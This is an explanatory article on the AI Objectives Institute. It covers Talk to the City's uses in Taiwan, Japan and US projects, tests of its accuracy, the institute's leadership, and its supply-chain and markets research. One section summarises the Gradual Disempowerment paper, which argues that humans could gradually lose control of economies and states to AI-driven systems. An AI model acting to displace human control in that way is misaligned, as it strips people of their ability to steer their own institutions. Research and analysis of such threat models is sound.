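A human analyst wrote the final cluster descriptions. The tool had proposed the names "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for two clusters. After examining the statements, the team renamed the first "Conservationism", because it concerned AI's own energy use, and the second "Techno-environmentalism", because it concerned using AI to fight environmental damage. Anthropic's model Claude summarised the youth cohort's discussion separately. Human analysts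 checked the AI summaries and wrote up the face-to-face meeting in Taiwan, which about 40 people attended.

The map left out the sharpest disagreements because it included only the 250 statements that had more than five votes and on which more than 75% of voters gave the same answer. Devine and colleagues described geopolitics as one of the more divisive clusters, but every statement in it had passed this filter. A policymaker looking for conflict would have done better to start with the statements that the filter removed.

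Recursive Public was a weak test of the tool's accuracy. People had already written their opinions as short statements, which are easier for the model to process than hours of interviews, and the team published no error rate for the project. The project did show that the map could help analysts navigate hundreds of statements.

### Taiwan and the Mina Foundation

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs ran its own consultation on generative AI in 2023. By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 Polis statements, according to *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a draft for the ministry's website. Of those who voted on whether AI-generated content should cite its sources, 95% agreed that it should. Voters split almost evenly, 36% to 35%, on whether the government's use of AI could be trusted.

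The ministry then held workshops in Taipei and Tainan for 95 people, more than 60% of whom came from digital technology and design. National Chengchi University, which helped design the workshops, drew up six discussion topics from the Polis opinions and existing research. AOI used the open data to make an interactive map in English and Mandarin. The map let outsiders explore the opinions, but there is no sign that it changed the workshops or government policy.

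The tool's largest body of text came from another Taiwanese project, the AI Assembly, in late 2023. More than 400 people took part in five workshops, which produced over 2,000 opinions. Turan and McKenzie reported that the tool found themes running through several workshops, such as "Society and Culture". They thought a human analyst might have kept to the workshops' official topics, but they didn't ask one to write a report for comparison. The themes are also broad enough to fit almost any discussion of AI.

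The report was thorough but hard to skim. Some topics reached the limit of ten subtopics, and lowering the limit risked lumping different ideas together. In one version, the model combined a question about whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' hospital visits with one about whether technology would leave fewer people to accompany them. Fewer hospital visits could be good news for a patient, but having fewer people around might mean more loneliness.

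The Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tested the tool on proposals for its own governance, with members voting and explaining their votes. Fewer than half responded, and many gave no reasons, so the report was thin. Turan and McKenzie suggested that a chatbot could ask members follow-up questions to get fuller answers, and AOI was already developing a tool to do this.

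## Leadership, uses and research since 2024

In 2024 Deger Turan became chief executive of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. He kept his title as president of AOI for a time. He appears with both titles in a 2024 episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, and AOI still called him its president in February 2025.

Most of Turan's biographies put the AOI job in the past. The Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan* places it before his move to Metaculus, and the Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* describes him as AOI's "first President and CEO". *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, from the AI safety research training programme MATS, lists the presidency as current in the heading but past in the text. Turan probably kept the title after handing over the daily work, and later biographies left out the overlap. It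 is unclear when his presidency ended.

Colleen McKenzie is the person most likely to have taken over. In May 2024, McKenzie handled questions about Talk to the City for the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), which listed McKenzie first on the tool's team, ahead of Turan and Brittney Gallagher. At least one directory lists McKenzie as executive director, but it gives no date for the title. It remains uncertain whether McKenzie, Gallagher or somebody else heads AOI in December 2026.

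The institute was still active in 2026, though it was publishing its newsletter less often. Reletter lists 14 issues of *AOI's Newsletter*, the latest from February 2026. The gaps between the last four grew from three months to six and then eight.

### Talk to the City in Taiwan and Japan

Audrey Tang describes Talk to the City as a tool for "broad listening", in which one listener hears many speakers, the reverse of broadcasting. *AOIのTTTCページにAudrey Tangのコメントがある* (2024) reproduces an endorsement from AOI's website in which Tang recalled that vTaiwan's volunteers could not afford in 2014 to interview a cross-section of the public and combine the answers without losing nuance. Tang wrote that with Talk to the City, this cost "has been reduced to essentially zero".

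This is true only of the analysis. Somebody still has to find a cross-section of the public and persuade them to talk, which costs about as much as it did in 2014. The Michigan trial also showed that the tool could lose a good deal of nuance.

Organizations in Taiwan had plans for the tool beyond the 2023 consultations. In a Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, Jia-Wei Cui said that the ministry, vTaiwan and Taiwan's AI Academy all wanted to use it, and that vTaiwan hoped to discuss a planned basic law on AI with the public. Taiwan's legislature passed the law in December 2025, but there is no sign that a Talk to the City report changed it.

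Early in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs received nearly 25,000 comments on its draft guidance about AI and copyright. Japanese users mapped public comments on the subject with Talk to the City, one of the applications that nishio describes. The map made the debate easier to follow, since few citizens would read thousands of comments. It couldn't show how common each opinion was among the public, because people choose whether to comment and an organised group can send hundreds of similar letters. The agency does not appear to have used the map in its decision.

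Takahiro Anno, an engineer and science-fiction writer, used the tool in his campaign for governor of Tokyo in July 2024. It sorted what people were writing online, and Anno revised his manifesto during the campaign as the public suggested changes. He came fifth with about 155,000 votes, a strong result for a newcomer without a party. The tool's effect on the result cannot be separated from that of the rest of his unusual campaign, which included an AI version of Anno that answered voters' questions.

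Nippon TV also used Talk to the City for an election programme. Television viewers can't click on a claim to read the quotation behind it, and they may mistake a large cluster for popular opinion when it only reflects who was writing online that week.

Digital Democracy 2030, a project that Anno helped launch, released Kouchou AI in 2025. This Japanese tool for broad listening reuses some of Talk to the City's open-source code. It keeps the embedding map from AOI's early version, so it may also place opposite opinions on one topic side by side. AOI probably influenced Japanese politics more by publishing its code than it could have by running projects there. But nobody seems to have measured whether any of these Japanese uses changed a policy or left voters better informed.

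### The current version and how to test it

AOI's own version keeps the 2024 design, which links each claim to a quotation. People can use it on AOI's website or run the software themselves. GainForest's copy of the code also accepts a Google Sheet.

Readers can't tell from a report's quotations what it leaves out. Suppose 90 residents ask a library to stay open longer and 10 say its wheelchair ramp is broken. A report that mentions only the opening hours covers 90% of the residents but half of the problems, even if every quotation in it is accurate.

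Research suggests that this kind of failure is common. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu and colleagues collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people rate summaries of those opinions for how well they represented the rater's own view, how informative they were and how neutral they were. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model on these ratings to act as an automatic judge and used it to test 18 language models. The models tended to underrepresent minority positions.

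This matters for Talk to the City because the tool puts the topics with the most claims first. However, the study tested summaries rather than AOI's full process. Extracting claims from one answer at a time should help, since the model has to process each of the ten complaints about the ramp before it can drop any. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones probably miss less, but an organiser would still want to check.

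The organiser could check by removing the ten complaints and running the analysis again. If the new report is much the same, the complaints had little influence. The organiser would have to repeat both runs several times, because a language model can word its output differently even when the input is the same. A simpler check is to add a few distinctive opinions to the answers and count how many appear in the report.

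In 2024 the AI Objectives Institute was working on a different test, a comparison with older methods that group texts by the words they share. It does not seem to have published the results. They would be useful because, if the older methods produced the same themes, the language model would mainly be contributing readable prose.

A small project is the best place for such checks. In 2026 the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan American nonprofit, published Departure Dialogues, which gathered the views of 50 federal employees who had lost their jobs the year before. Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) describes the use of AI to find patterns in the answers but doesn't name the software, so it is unclear whether Talk to the City was used. With 50 participants, one person could read everything and list what the AI had missed.

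The project's results were meant for Congress. POPVOX wanted it to hear from people who carry out its laws, since hearings are often performances and official audits usually come after the fact. A common complaint was that Congress keeps adding requirements and seldom removes any. Vikki Stein, who had worked at the US Agency for International Development for 30 years, said that each reporting rule was reasonable in itself but together they took staff away from the programmes.

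POPVOX published an index of the legislation concerned and a guide to its methods alongside the findings. It recommended that committees collect such evidence whenever they renew a law. Nextgov's report came a week after publication, too early to show whether any committee had done so.

In July 2026, DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, distinguished tools that strengthen people's ability to deliberate from tools that replace it. Talk to the City can do either. A council can give residents its report at the start of a meeting so that they can spend the evening on the points where they disagree, but if the council uses the report in place of the meeting, residents lose the chance to hear one another and change their minds.

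AOI had taken up this problem a year earlier, in Shu Yang Lin's "Goldilocks" framework of June 2025. Its goal is to use neither too little AI nor too much. The metaphor is a useful warning against automating everything, but the right amount differs from task to task. Heavy use of AI to translate residents' comments may widen a discussion, while even light use of it to write the final recommendation may take away the step where people have to settle their differences. To show that a process strengthens deliberation, AOI would have to compare groups that met with and without the tool and see which understood their opponents better afterwards.

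### Gradual Disempowerment

In January 2025 Turan co-authored *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The paper also explains how people in power might lose their reason to read reports, which would make even a perfect report useless. Turan listed both AOI and Metaculus as affiliations. None of the other five authors listed AOI, and the two lead authors worked elsewhere.

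The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these systems need people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if its leaders care little about them.

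AI could remove the second reason. If machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff will lose to those that don't. A state that taxes AI companies' profits will depend less on its citizens, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each system could normally correct the others, but here they push in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

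People might feel prosperous while losing control of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people decide how to use all of them. Later it produces 1,000, and people control 200. They are twice as rich as before, but they no longer choose how four fifths of the output is used. Kulveit and colleagues called this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

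*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups the paper with others that assume both uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. The paper's argument does depend on that progress, because people keep their bargaining power as long as employers need them. The assumption looks safer in late 2026 than it did when the paper appeared.

The claim about states is more open to doubt. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments also depend less on taxing their people. Many of these governments are autocratic, which supports the argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of a state's revenue. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that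 would need its people for almost nothing.

The paper exposes a limit of AOI's Talk to the City. The tool can make deliberate steering more effective by giving a government a more precise account of what people want, but it does not make the government depend on them. It might still help if citizens used it to agree on laws that protect their influence while politicians still needed their votes and work.

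### Supply chains and simulations

AOI's AI Supply Chain Observatory deals with a more immediate way automated decisions can harm people. It aims to find early warning signs and root causes of serious disruptions, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Supply Chain Observatory* (2023). It studies problems including panic buying, sudden price swings and the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in what customers buy becomes a large change in what factories make.

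A made-up example shows how the bullwhip effect works. A shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep two weeks' stock of a medicine, and customers normally buy 100 boxes a week. One week they buy 110. The shop replaces those and orders 20 more, because two weeks' stock is now 220 boxes instead of 200. The wholesaler assumes orders will stay at 130, so it raises its own stock in the same way, and so does the factory.

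| | Each firm sees only its own orders | Everyone sees what customers buy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 130 | 130 |
| Wholesaler orders | 190 | 150 |
| Factory makes | 370 | 170 |

A 10% rise in sales has led the factory to almost quadruple its output, and it will probably have to cut back sharply afterwards. Purchasing software that reacts within minutes could make such swings faster. But if the firms share their sales figures, the factory makes 170 boxes. As with the two fishing fleets, the remedy is coordination, and no firm has to change its goals for it to work.

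The observatory's most visible activity is an annual hackathon, where teams build software or propose policies over a day or two. The first was about the supply of cancer drugs, and the 2025 event was about extreme weather. The 2025 judges included supply chain executives, academics and an AI researcher from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *AI Supply Chain Hackathon 2026*, AOI announced a third event on food banks, which many people rely on after a disaster. It was scheduled for 24 to 26 June 2026 in Sunnyvale, California, though AOI had first planned to open it on 4 March.

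Hackathons are a cheap way to bring together people who seldom meet, and a hospital buyer may know of problems that programmers would not think of. But hackathons rarely produce something a hospital can rely on, because that takes months of testing with real orders. There is no sign that a food bank or drug supplier has adopted a winning entry, or that the observatory has warned of an actual shortage.

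AOI also started Transformative Simulations Research, which uses wargames and computer simulations to study how people might respond to very powerful AI. In a wargame, players take roles such as a government or an AI company and react to events. This can reveal problems that planners overlooked, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act. But a wargame can't show how likely the events are, and different groups of players may behave quite differently. The project has had little visible influence so far.

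### Markets as Learning Optimizers

The project closest to Eckersley's original comparison is Markets as Learning Optimizers, which studies how AI and social systems optimise and how understanding each might help in aligning the other. A LessWrong post from outside the institute, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, names Aanjaneya Kumar and Anders Sandberg at AOI among those who had noticed the likeness between markets and machine learning, then sets out a mathematical version of it.

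The central idea concerns backpropagation, the method by which a neural network learns. This method compares the network's output with the desired result, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change at each point would have improved the outcome. Prices can do something similar. Suppose a mill turns a kilogram of grain into 0.8 kilograms of flour, a bakery makes 1.5 loaves from each kilogram of flour, and customers will pay $2 for one more loaf. Another kilogram of flour is then worth 1.5 × $2 = $3 to the bakery, and another kilogram of grain 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 to the mill. Backpropagation would multiply the same numbers in the same order.

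The post proves that a simple chain of firms adjusts exactly as a neural network would in training if each firm changes its methods in whichever direction most raises its own profit at current prices. No firm has to know what the final customer wants, because the price it faces already contains that information.

This improves on a loose analogy, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai's objection that a market has no objective function for anyone to edit. The model starts by assuming one, the equally weighted sum of all consumers' satisfaction. In a real market, people with more money have more influence on prices, and a hungry person who can't pay for bread sends no signal back to the mill. The post leaves wealth and competition for later work and acknowledges that consumers' goals come from outside the model.

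The result could still be useful to AOI if it led somebody to borrow a method. For example, engineers can detect when a network's corrections are becoming unstable, and their methods might help the observatory spot a growing bullwhip effect. AOI does not seem to have shown that a method from either field works in the other.

### A lab for incentives

By March 2026 the AI Objectives Institute described itself on its home page as a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures", and it was hiring economists, engineers and writers. The page still credited Eckersley and mentioned markets and bureaucracies, but it now listed "free markets" among the means of serving human objectives. Eckersley had written of transforming capitalism, wording that drew complaints on LessWrong.

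Decoding an incentive means working out what a person or firm gains from a choice, and realigning it means changing that gain. As an invented example, suppose an AI company would earn $20 million by releasing a model a month early, with a 2% chance of an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The expected harm is $40 million, so society loses overall from the early release, but the company profits because others bear the harm. A law that makes the company pay for accidents would not change its decision if it can pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt, because its own expected loss would be only $10 million. An economist might suggest compulsory insurance, which would make the company pay for the full risk in advance.

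AOI has published little work of this kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the strongest analysis of incentives connected with the institute, but it is the work of several organisations and contains no detailed plan for changing those incentives. The supply chain project examines how firms react to one another, mostly outside the AI industry. A regulator could use Talk to the City to learn which outcomes people want, but not what would persuade an AI company to provide them. The job advertisement suggests that AOI plans to do more of this work.
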